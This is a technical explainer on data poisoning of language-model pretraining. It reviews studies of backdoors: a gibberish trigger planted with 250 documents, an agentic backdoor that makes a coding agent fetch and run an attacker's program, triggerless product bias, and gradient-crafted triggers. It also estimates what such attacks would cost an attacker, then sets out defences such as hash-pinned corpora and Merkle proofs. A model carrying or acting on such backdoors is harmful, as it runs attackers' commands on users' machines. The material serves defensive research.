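A poisoned comment or edited page that gets past the crawler and the filters is one document among billions. Whether it changes a model depends on how many similar documents there are, what behaviour they teach and what training comes afterwards. The estimate that an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages assumed that 250 poisoned documents are enough. The figure of 250 comes from experiments with a simple backdoor, and harder behaviours have taken far more documents.

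Researchers state the dose as either a poison rate or a count. A rate of 0.1% of tokens means 100 million poisoned tokens in a corpus of 100 billion, and 1.1 billion in one the size of Covenant-72B's. If the rate determines whether the poison works, an attacker has to plant more of it in a larger corpus. If the count does, a larger corpus gives no protection, and it also includes more pages that an attacker could have poisoned.

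### 250 documents and a gibberish backdoor

To find out which of the two matters, Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard runs used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for matching data to model size, so the smallest model trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

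The backdoor made a model write gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. Few attackers would want this behaviour for its own sake, but researchers can measure it during pretraining, before a model can follow instructions. They measured it with perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A model that gives every token in a text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10 on that text. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the text was visibly damaged.

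With 250 or 500 documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both. The backdoor also appeared at a similar stage of each run, after the model had trained on a similar number of poisoned documents.

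Fine-tuning gave the same picture. Souly and colleagues taught a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests but to comply when a trigger followed them. They varied the size of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and fitted a formula to the attack success rate:

success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. To reach 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. Other formulas might fit the same results, so this one is a poor guide outside the range they tested. Within that range, a hundred times more data hardly changed the dose.

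### What further training removes

A model trains on a lot of clean text after its last poisoned document. In the Pythia experiment, where the poison taught the model to switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues continued with at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining after the attack success rate had reached almost 100%. The rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had spread the poison over the earlier batches. They had only three such runs and drew no general rule from them.

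Clean training also made the backdoor harder to discover. Right after the poisoning, some models switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. These mistaken switches soon disappeared, while the real trigger lost its effect much more gradually.

Fine-tuning against the planted behaviour worked better. After 2,000 examples in which the model had to answer German questions in English, the Pythia backdoor almost vanished. But developers would have no reason to train a model not to switch to German after an odd phrase, though they routinely train models to refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the full tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

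Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, had tested that on a smaller range of models. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of them poisoned. They then tuned the models on clean data, first with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates sample answers, and then with preference training, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The poison imitated the chat formats of other models, because an outside attacker would not know which format the developer would use.

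| Behaviour the poison taught | Needs a trigger | Result after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which can leak private instructions | Yes | Survived; above 1 billion parameters, it leaked more than a hand-written attack on clean models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable rise in unsafe answers |
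| Preferring one product over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | Survived, for products and facts alike |

The failure with harmful requests fits the idea that tuning removes what it directly opposes, since the tuning data included safety examples. But the trigger still had an effect: the poisoned models often wrote incoherent text after it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models, which had completed only about 5% of a full pretraining run, were too weak to answer a harmful request coherently. A better-trained model might learn the behaviour, so the result is weak evidence that safety tuning would then remove it.

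Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates, cutting the rate tenfold each time. At 0.01% of tokens the attack worked about as well as at 0.1%, and at 0.001% it still clearly survived tuning, but at 0.0001% it did not. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the last two rates are one million and 100,000 poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents and succeeded with 250, which is 168,000 and 420,000 tokens at their average of 1,680 tokens per document. The two groups used different documents and tests, but both results put the threshold for gibberish somewhere between 100,000 and one million tokens. Zhang and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, so their runs alone could not show whether the attack depends on the number of poisoned tokens or on their share of the text.

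### A backdoor that runs commands

Attackers can easily make a model produce gibberish, but people are likely to notice it. To take over computers, an attacker would need the model to carry out a particular action. Models now often work as agents that run commands on their users' machines, and Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to make such an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server.

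The researchers trained models with the Qwen3 design at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each on 100 billion tokens from FineWeb, a corpus that volunteer runs also use. The poison made up 0.1% of tokens, about 500,000 short documents. After pretraining, the models went through clean supervised fine-tuning, clean preference training and finally reinforcement learning on command-line tasks, in which a program checked the answers. The researchers trained each poisoned model three times with different random seeds.

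The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it, such as on a web page. The other was an ordinary string, a type of file path that could already exist on a certain company's computers, so the user's own request would set off the backdoor. They tested each trigger on about 1,000 prompts, running every prompt 32 times. They counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once, because a real agent would meet the trigger many times. The table shows the share of prompts that succeeded beside the share of single attempts that succeeded, after all the tuning.

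| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The rare trigger did worse partly because it appeared in an unrelated task, while the ordinary trigger came with a request to set something up, where downloading a program is a natural next step. The rare trigger's successes also came mostly from a small group of prompts. If every attempt had the same 1.8% chance, 1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts, but only 10.5% did.

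The results varied a lot between training runs. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the three runs with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The averages for the rare trigger are just as uncertain, with runs at 4 billion parameters ranging from 3.8% to 20.0%.

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor much more effective. With the ordinary trigger, the average for the largest model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after this stage, and the later stages hardly changed it. Hu and colleagues explain that a pretrained model has not yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. Once it learns that format from clean examples, it can carry out the behavior it learned from the poisoned data. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could therefore underestimate the problem.

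Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. On five standard benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Without the trigger, the tuned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and clean models never issued it. The backdoor worked almost as often with file paths that were absent from the poison as with paths that were in it, so blocking a list of known paths would not have stopped it.

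Poison written as ordinary prose worked better than poison that resembled the final behaviour. Hu and colleagues wrote one set of documents as mock conversations in which an agent obeyed the trigger, and another as prose that stated the connection between trigger and behaviour as a fact. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate on the largest model was 3.2% for the conversations and 92.7% for the prose. They suggest that clean tuning overwrites a habit of replying in a certain way more easily than a belief about what a situation calls for.

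### Harder behaviours need more documents

A rate of 0.1% of tokens is far above the 250-document dose, so Hu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with less poison, using the largest model, the rare trigger and a single training run per dose. The attack succeeded on 20.0% of prompts at the full dose, 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% (14 in 1,000) with 2,500, which made up 0.0005% of the corpus's tokens. With 2,500 documents, about one attempt in 1,400 succeeded. That rate is small, and the rise from 0.8% to 1.4% of prompts is probably noise, but the attack never succeeded on the same tasks without the trigger.

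With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five runs produced the command. That number had no measurable effect here, though it reliably causes gibberish in a model with 13 billion parameters.

These runs don't show whether the harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training text. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the result was 0.8% for the largest model (100 billion tokens of text), 20.8% for the middle one (40 billion) and 0.6% for the smallest (15 billion). The three results should have been close if only the number mattered, and the smallest model should have been the most affected if only the share mattered, since it had the least clean text. Each result comes from a single training run, so random variation could explain either discrepancy.

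Fine-tuning experiments give better evidence on how many poisoned examples are needed. *SilentCall* (2026) studies backdoors that make an agent call a tool without the user noticing. It reports 161 runs with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 ordinary ones. A run counted as backdoored if at least 90% of triggered tests succeeded. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that level, even when they made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples, and their share of the data did not predict it. The amount of ordinary data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues, but the results agree.

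The attacker also needs ordinary data in the training set, because it teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. If there is too much poison relative to ordinary examples, the model misbehaves all the time, which anybody can notice. This limit hardly matters in a web corpus, where clean text far outweighs poison.

So the number of poisoned documents seems to matter more than the rate, but the number needed depends on the behaviour. To get 2,500 documents in at the earlier estimate of a 0.13% chance of success per page, an attacker who plants comments would have to try about 1.9 million pages and post about 65,000 comments, for a backdoor that worked on 1.4% of prompts. The full 500,000 documents would take attempts on 385 million pages and about 13 million comments, and comments are shorter than the documents Hu and colleagues used. An attacker with whole websites could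 publish that much text without posting on anybody else's pages, but the text would still have to pass the filters.

### Do larger models resist poison better?

Hu and colleagues found that larger models were easier to poison. Graf and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least after tuning. They trained five models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3 mixed with short comment-like texts that favoured one company or product over a competitor. The poison had no trigger. They tested each model on pairs of answers that differed only in which name they favoured, and recorded how often the model gave the higher probability to the answer the attacker would prefer. Clean models did so in 51% to 57% of cases.

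Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same poisoning rate the largest model saw 20 times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest. The first column below gives the number of poisoned tokens, which is the poisoning rate times the corpus size. The last two columns show how many percentage points the poison added to the clean model's score, before and after supervised fine-tuning.

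| Poisoned tokens (approx.) | Parameters | Rate (tokens) | Shift before tuning | Shift after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 52 million | 1.3 billion | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

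Before tuning, the shift closely follows the number of poisoned tokens. The smallest model at a rate of 0.1% and the largest at 0.01% received similar numbers of poisoned tokens, and their shifts are almost identical. Beyond a few million poisoned tokens, more poison adds nothing. Graf and colleagues describe the effect as roughly stable across model sizes, which is true at a rate of 0.1%, where all the models had reached this ceiling. At lower rates, the shift grew from the smallest model to the largest, from 9.5 to 18.7 points at 0.01% and from 3.0 to 11.2 at 0.001%, as expected under a constant-count rule.

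After tuning, however, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, while the largest kept about 14%, even though it had seen far more poison. Each score comes from only 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of names, so a gap of a point or two means little, but the drop at the largest sizes appears at all three rates.

Several differences in design could account for the disagreement with Hu and colleagues:

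- The preference had no trigger, so it was part of how the model answers ordinary questions, which is what tuning reshapes. The clean tuning data of Hu and colleagues never contained their trigger and gave the model little reason to unlearn its response.
- Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts per experiment, so each must have recurred thousands of times in the larger corpora. Hu and colleagues used hundreds of thousands of different documents. A model can learn a repeated text by heart without learning a rule that carries over to new situations.
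- The corpus grew with the model in one study and stayed at 100 billion tokens in the other. The smallest model of Hu and colleagues got 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25, so their comparison mixes the effect of size with the effect of how long a model had trained for its size.
- The two studies hardly overlap in size. Most of the decline that Graf and colleagues saw had happened by 709 million parameters, where the range of Hu and colleagues begins.

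The poison's conversational form may also have contributed. Most of Graf and colleagues' poison imitated a chat, and Hu and colleagues' mock conversations also faded in tuning. But when Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels, the shift in their largest model disappeared entirely after tuning, so form cannot be the whole explanation.

The other experiments don't settle the question. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked their prompts more readily but saw no clear pattern for the other behaviours, possibly because none of the models had trained for long enough. Souly and colleagues, whose poison made models produce gibberish, found no difference between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. A test could separate these explanations by planting the same documents in models of several sizes and changing only one of the listed features at a time.

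### Triggers that the corpus does not contain

In all these backdoors, the trigger appears somewhere in the poison, so a defender who guessed the trigger could search the corpus for it. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) show in *Winter Soldier* that a model can learn a response to a trigger that no training document contains. They wanted to let dataset owners plant a secret in their data and later check whether somebody else's model had trained on it, but an attacker could use the same method.

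It relies on the fact that training affects a model only through gradients. Bouaziz and colleagues chose a secret prompt and a secret answer, both made of random tokens, and computed the gradient that would teach a model to connect them. They then searched for other texts whose gradients point in the same direction. Their measure was the cosine similarity of two gradients a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

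which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they have nothing in common. In a model with two parameters, suppose the secret has the gradient (3, 4). A text with the gradient (6, 8) has a similarity of (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, so training on it moves the parameters just as training on the secret would. A text with the gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0 and teaches nothing about the secret. For a real model, the similarity is far below 1, and the method makes up for it with many poisoned texts and repetition.

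The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters on 5 to 10 billion tokens. Less than 0.005% of the tokens were poison, and in one test the method still worked at 0.001%, or 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. To check for the secret, they looked at whether the tokens of its answer were among the model's 20 most likely continuations. The vocabulary had 49,136 tokens, so a random token would be among those 20 by chance 0.04% of the time, and five in a row would be about once in 10¹⁷ tries. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

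In a 2025 version of the paper, Bouaziz and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to this poison, and that poison made with one size of model also worked on others. The poison did not significantly change the models' benchmark scores. But the poisoned texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality, so filtering the corpus with it would probably have removed the poison before training. The planted answers were only a few random tokens long, and nobody has shown that indirect poison can teach a model to carry out a harmful command.

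### Sizes and training methods nobody has tested

The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and the largest that also went through realistic tuning had 7 billion. Covenant-72B is more than five times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model, and Llama 3.1 405B is about 31 times its size. The largest poisoned corpus had 260 billion tokens, compared with 1.1 trillion for Covenant-72B and 15 trillion for Llama. If the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant at that scale, 250 would still plant a gibberish backdoor. If the attack instead needs a fixed share of the corpus, such as Zhang and colleagues' 0.001%, Covenant-72B's corpus would need 11 million poisoned tokens, or about 6,500 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used. The evidence up to 260 billion tokens favours a constant number, but it covers a single backdoor.

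None of these papers reports a run with the long local training and heavy compression that volunteer runs use, and training settings can greatly change how much poison is needed. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, the number of poisoned examples needed for a success rate above 80% rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value.

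Compression could weaken the poison. A Covenant-72B peer adds back only 95% of its leftover in each round, so any part of the poison's effect too small to be sent would fade by half in about 14 rounds. In the example of 250 documents, a peer would train on a poisoned one only about once in 370 rounds, and the leftover from one would be gone long before the next. Small effects from many documents could not add up in the leftover as they can in ordinary training.

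Compression could also strengthen the poison's effect. Text that a model predicts poorly tends to change it more, so a poisoned document may cause unusually large changes in some parameters. The peer would send those changes, while compression would drop many of the small changes from ordinary text. The peer's other 29 batches and the averaging with other peers would then weaken the effect, but nobody has measured by how much.

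An operator could measure how the dose of poison affects a run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large runs at several doses and check which survive. In a volunteer run, the operator could add the test documents to the corpus before assigning shards, and honest peers would train on them like any other text.

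## What fixing a corpus with hashes does and does not protect

An operator who adds test documents to a corpus, or deletes a poisoned one, needs every peer to train on the same new version. The operator can ensure this by pinning the corpus, which means recording hashes of its exact version so that any later change can be detected. Pinning also defeats several attacks on downloads, but only those that happen after the hashes are computed.

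### Hashing the files and checking them

Pinning takes four steps:

1. The operator computes a hash, usually SHA-256, of every shard.
2. The operator writes the hashes into a manifest, a list of all the files in the corpus with the hash of each.
3. The operator publishes the manifest and may also sign it.
4. Before training, each peer hashes the shard it has downloaded and compares the result with the manifest. If they differ, the peer discards the file.

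A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of 10,000 shards fit into 320 kilobytes. The operator can also hash the manifest. Changing any shard changes its entry in the manifest, which changes the manifest's hash, so that one hash covers the whole corpus and is short enough to write into the training code.

If the manifest sits in the same storage as the shards, an intruder who replaces a shard can replace its hash too. This can be detected if the operator signs the manifest with a secret key, because anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone holding the secret key approved the list, but a thief who steals the key can approve a different one.

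Carlini and colleagues suggest recording datasets in a public log, like the logs that record websites' security certificates. A maintainer, or an intruder using the maintainer's account, could then not give some people different files unnoticed. The joint government guidance on AI data from 2025 contains a similar idea. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), the guidance advises organisations to check stored and transmitted data against hashes and track changes in signed ledgers that allow only additions.

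Peers can easily skip the comparison in step 4. According to MosaicML's *Shard Retrieval*, the company's software, which downloads shards while a model trains, checks hashes only if the user turns the check on and whoever made the shards recorded their hashes beforehand. The check may also slow down loading.

### Proving that one shard belongs

A peer that needs only one shard doesn't have to download the whole manifest. The operator can arrange the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure that Srivastava and colleagues used for checkpoints. With four shards, and H for the hash function, it looks like this:

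```
               root = H(h12, h34)
               /                \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)      h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /       \            /       \
      h1         h2        h3         h4
      |          |         |          |
   shard 1    shard 2   shard 3    shard 4
```

Suppose a peer knows the root and downloads shard 3. The server also sends two hashes, h4 and h12. The peer hashes the shard to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34. If the result equals the root, shard 3 belongs to the corpus and holds the third position. If somebody has altered the shard, h3 comes out different, and so does every hash above it. A dishonest server would have to find values of h4 and h12 that still produce the right root, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

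The proof grows slowly with the corpus, and for 10,000 shards it takes 14 hashes, or 448 bytes. The peer still has to get the root from a source it trusts, because a server that could choose the root could build a valid tree over any files.

### Names that move and identifiers that do not

Dataset hosts already provide a way to pin a corpus. Hugging Face keeps the history of each dataset repository in Git, which records every saved version of the files as a commit. Hugging Face's developer guide, *Load*, explains that a program can request a particular version by branch, tag or commit identifier. The guide's first example specifies none of these, so a program written that way gets the newest version on the main branch.

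A branch is a name for a line of work, and it moves to the new version whenever the owner saves a change. Suppose an operator's code requests the main branch of "riverlab/old-newspapers". If Riverlab replaces a file on 10 March, peers that download before that date will have different data from those that download after it, though all of them ran the same code. A tag is a label that normally stays on one version, but the owner can delete it and attach it to another.

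Git computes a commit identifier by hashing a record of the files, the earlier commits and details such as the author and date, so a different set of files gets a different identifier. Large data files stay outside Git, which stores a small pointer to each one. According to Hugging Face's *MDB Shard File Format Specification*, these pointers refer to the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit identifier also covers the data and can serve as the hash of a manifest.

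A commit identifier also protects against somebody who re-registers an abandoned account name. The new owner's repository would not contain the old commit, so the request would fail instead of returning the new owner's files. It would succeed only if somebody uploaded the original version again. A failed request still leaves the run without data, so the operator needs its own copy.

Some public corpora have no commit to pin. In March 2026, Hugging Face added a second kind of storage, which its *Storage Buckets* describes as "non-versioned and mutable". The owner can overwrite a file in a bucket, and no identifier leads back to the old one. The full version of the code collection in Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, more than 110 terabytes, is in such a bucket. The collection lists a SHA-1 hash (an older, weaker type) for each source file, but the list is in the same bucket, so the owner can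 overwrite it too. Anyone who wants to pin this corpus has to hash the files when they download them and keep the results.

### Hashes for lists of addresses

Hashes work best against split-view poisoning, in which the content behind a listed web address changes after the dataset's release. The maintainer adds a hash of each picture to the list, and a downloader discards any picture that doesn't match. Of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied, only the face collections PubFig and FaceScrub had such hashes. Neither came with an official download program, so the researchers looked at the six most popular unofficial ones for each. In each group of six, only one program could check the hashes, and the one for PubFig required a separate step.

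The maintainers of six more datasets, including LAION-400M, added SHA-256 hashes of their images after the researchers contacted them. The researchers also added an optional hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

A hash detects changes only to the data it covers. LAION had earlier published hashes of each address and caption in its billion-picture lists. Those hashes would still have matched after someone swapped the picture at an address, because the swap changes neither the address nor the caption.

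Checking hashes can discard most of a picture dataset. Carlini and colleagues had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and downloaded the pictures again from the same addresses in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million, a third of the dataset, matched their original hashes. Websites often resize, crop or recompress pictures, and any of these changes the hash.

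A perceptual hash changes little when a picture changes little, so checking against one would keep many slightly altered pictures. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes. But an attacker can alter a harmful picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so these hashes give little protection against deliberate swaps.

A corpus that contains the text itself avoids the dilemma. Nobody has a harmless reason to alter a file in a fixed release, so a hash mismatch means that the file is damaged, altered or from another version. The peer can discard it and download the right one.

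### Identifiers computed from the content

*The Stack v2*, an earlier collection of computer code, shows how to publish a list of addresses without exposing it to split-view poisoning. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) says its makers built it on the archive of Software Heritage, an organisation that collects public source code. *From Code Archival to Knowledge Graph* (2026) reports that the archive held more than 27 billion different files in December 2025.

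Each file in the archive has an identifier, called a SWHID, computed from the file's contents. A SWHID matches only those contents, wherever they are stored, whereas the owner of a web address can change what is there. The Stack v2 gives users these identifiers instead of the code, so they have to fetch the code file by file, as Chinglin notes in *How to download the dataset in bulk?*, a post on the dataset's discussion page. A user who recomputes each file's identifier will notice any substitution.

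According to ISO's *SoftWare Hash IDentifier (SWHID) Specification V1.2* (2025), the scheme depends on SHA-1. In 2017, researchers constructed two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, so an attacker could in principle prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash. The attacker would have to create both files, because nobody knows how to match the hash of somebody else's existing file, and then replace the harmless one with the harmful one in the archive.

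These identifiers fix the source files, but models are usually trained on altered copies. Before training StarCoder 2 on The Stack v2, its developers removed names, email addresses and passwords from the code, while the archived files still contain them. The identifiers therefore cannot confirm that the model was trained on the right text.

### When the hash is computed

The table shows the steps a document passes through from its author to a peer, and where the known attacks occur. It assumes that the compilers hash their release, that the operator hashes the tokenized shards, and that people check the data against those hashes.

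| Step | How poison can enter | Compilers' hash of the release | Operator's hash of the tokenized shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody writes a page | A planted comment, or a new page on a lapsed domain | Preserves the poison | Preserves the poison |
| A crawler or snapshot copies it | An edit timed just before the copy | Preserves the poison | Preserves the poison |
| Compilers filter the pages | A change to files on the compilers' machines | Preserves the poison | Preserves the poison |
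| Compilers release the corpus | In a list of addresses without hashes, a swapped picture | Preserves the poison if computed after the swap | Preserves the poison |
| Compilers hash the release | | Protection starts here | |
| The operator copies the release | A stranger's files under a reused name, or a swapped picture | Detects the change | Preserves the poison |
| The operator tokenizes the copy | Documents added during conversion | Cannot match the new files | Preserves the poison |
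| The operator hashes the shards | | | Protection starts here |
| Peers download the shards and train | An altered file in shared storage | Cannot match the new files | Detects the change |

A hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so an early hash catches more than a late one. The difference is large for datasets that added hashes years after their release. Carlini and colleagues published backup hashes for datasets of which they had original or nearly original copies. If somebody swapped a picture before the researchers downloaded a nearly original copy, the hash from that copy matches the swapped picture.

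For some sources, the best time to prevent poisoning is before anyone computes a hash. Carlini and colleagues propose that Wikipedia copy each article, wait a day, and then apply the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, to keep timed edits out of the final snapshot. Based on their measurements of how long bad edits lasted, waiting a day instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many in the snapshot.

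Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would also help. Since a bad edit lasts 2.5 hours on average, the researchers estimate that about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90%, of articles would escape poisoning. An attacker who repeats the edit, or makes one that looks correct, could do better than either estimate suggests.

### Poison that the hash preserves

If a poisoned document is already in the files, pinning guarantees that every peer, and every other group that later trains on the same version, receives it intact. Besides hashes, the 2025 guidance on AI data recommends that organisations require dataset providers to certify that their data is free from compromise. Such a certificate is only as reliable as the provider's search for poison, and a provider that used a web crawl would have had to search billions of pages.

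Fixing the corpus with hashes makes poison easier to deal with once somebody finds it. Suppose a researcher reports a poisoned document in shard 3. Because the corpus is fixed and a published seed assigned the shards, the operator can work out which peers trained on shard 3 and in which rounds. If the operator saved a checkpoint from before the first of those rounds, it can restart from it. Without a fixed version, nobody could be sure the reported document was ever in the run.

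To remove the document, the operator publishes a new shard 3 and a new root. In the four-shard tree, only h3, h34 and the root change, so peers need to replace just one shard. Peers and validators must switch in the same round, or honest work on the old shard will look like cheating. Validators also need to keep the old shard if they may still have to check updates from earlier rounds.

### From the public release to the tokenized copy

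Operators may convert the text to tokens before peers download it, as the operator of Covenant-72B did. Peers then cannot check their files directly against the compilers' hashes, which were computed from the text files in the public release.

Suppose an operator downloads a release file with 100,000 documents, checks its hash and converts it to a shard. Somebody with access to the converting machine adds one document. The operator then hashes the shard, which now has 100,001 documents, enters the hash in the manifest and signs the manifest. Every peer's download matches that hash, which proves that the peers have the same copy but not that the copy is faithful to the release. An honest mistake, such as a program that cuts off the ends of long documents, would go undetected in the same way.

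Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train small language models, is an everyday example outside volunteer runs. According to its *Data setup* page, contestants download tokenized FineWeb shards and don't need to process raw text themselves. The download program finds the shards by reading a manifest from the same repository, according to the *Data pipeline* page. Anybody who controlled the repository could therefore change the shards and the manifest together, and even a contestant who had verified FineWeb itself would have no simple way to tell.

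### Rebuilding the copy

Someone outside the operator's team can close this gap by repeating the conversion. The operator would publish the commit identifier of the release, the tokenizer, the exact version of the conversion program and the order of the documents, including the seed of any random shuffle. The outsider would download that commit, run the program and compare the hashes of the output with the operator's manifest. Two machines can produce identical files because tokenizing splits text and looks up the pieces in a fixed vocabulary, without the rounding that makes training hard to repeat.

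A checker could also rebuild only a sample of the shards. If 250 added documents sit in 250 different shards out of 10,000, a checker who rebuilds 100 random shards has about a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If all 250 are in the same shard, the chance is 1%, and only a full rebuild is sure to find it.

A thorough shuffle also makes sampling harder, because each shard then contains documents from all over the release. If the operator published the origin of every document, the checker could look up random documents one at a time. But a corpus the size of Covenant-72B's has about 1.1 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens, and looking up a million of them would have only about a 20% chance of finding any of the 250 poisoned ones.

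Several obstacles can prevent even a full rebuild:

- The recipe may be incomplete. A developer's published code for assembling training text from The Stack v2 puts the files of each project in random order and adds the project's name half the time, without setting a random seed. Two people who run it on the same files get different text, and neither can reproduce what the StarCoder 2 team used.
- Some steps may use a trained model. The makers of The Stack v3 used one to find personal details in the code and replace them. Rounding differences between GPUs could change its decision in a borderline case, and one changed word is enough to change the hash of a shard.
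- The release may have changed for good reasons. Programmers can ask to have their code removed from The Stack, and BigCode's *The Stack* requires users to move to the newest allowed version so that removals take effect. A checker who compares an older tokenized copy with the newest release will find documents that are missing from the release. Some belong to people who asked for removal, and a planted document would look the same.
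- The files may be too large. The full version of The Stack v3 takes up 53 terabytes in compressed form. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need 49 days to download it, before any processing.

Volunteer runs could divide the work, since few peers could repeat the whole conversion alone. Each checker would rebuild some of the shards and publish the hashes. If a checker reported a mismatch, others could settle the dispute by rebuilding only that shard.

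## Where volunteer runs get their data and how they fix it

Rebuilding a run's shards requires knowing which public files the operator started from and what it did to them. In seven volunteer runs from 2021 to 2026, operators named most of their public datasets, often with percentages, but published much less about the copies that peers trained on.

### The public datasets

The 2021 Bengali run described in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* trained on a mix of Bengali Wikipedia and OSCAR, a multilingual corpus extracted from Common Crawl. Bengali Wikipedia is one of the smaller Wikipedias, which are often easier to poison with timed edits. The training program streamed the text, downloading examples as it trained, so volunteers did not have to store the whole corpus.

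For their image generator, Borzunov and colleagues used the first 100 million image-caption pairs in LAION-400M, a list of web addresses that Carlini's group later showed to be vulnerable to split-view poisoning. They skipped about 10% of the images because of short captions, extreme aspect ratios or not-safe-for-work labels.

Later runs trained language models on far more text. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on one trillion tokens, using machines from 30 providers. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives each dataset's share of the mixture, which the operator changed about 80% of the way through training. The last column shows the estimated number of tokens from each dataset, assuming the change came at exactly 80%.

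| Dataset | Share before the change | Share after the change | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 55% | 80% | 600 billion |
| StackV1-popular, a selection from the first version of The Stack | 20% | 10% | 180 billion |
| FineWeb | 10% | 10% | 100 billion |
| DCLM-baseline | 10% | 0% | 80 billion |
| OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages | 5% | 0% | 40 billion |

Nous Research planned a much longer run for Consilience, its model with 40 billion parameters, using 14 trillion tokens from FineWeb, 4 trillion from its multilingual companion FineWeb-2 and one trillion of code from The Stack v2. The Stack v2 supplied only about 0.2 trillion tokens, so Nous planned to use each file about five times to reach one trillion. The company says it chose these broad datasets over specialised ones that mainly raise benchmark scores.

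The run stopped far short of the plan, and Lidin and colleagues list the published checkpoint at 1.2 trillion tokens. If the mixture stayed constant, the model had trained on about 6% of the FineWeb text and about 63 billion tokens of code, equal to 32% of The Stack v2. A poisoned code file was therefore about five times as likely to reach the model as a poisoned web page, because of a mixture chosen for reasons unrelated to security.

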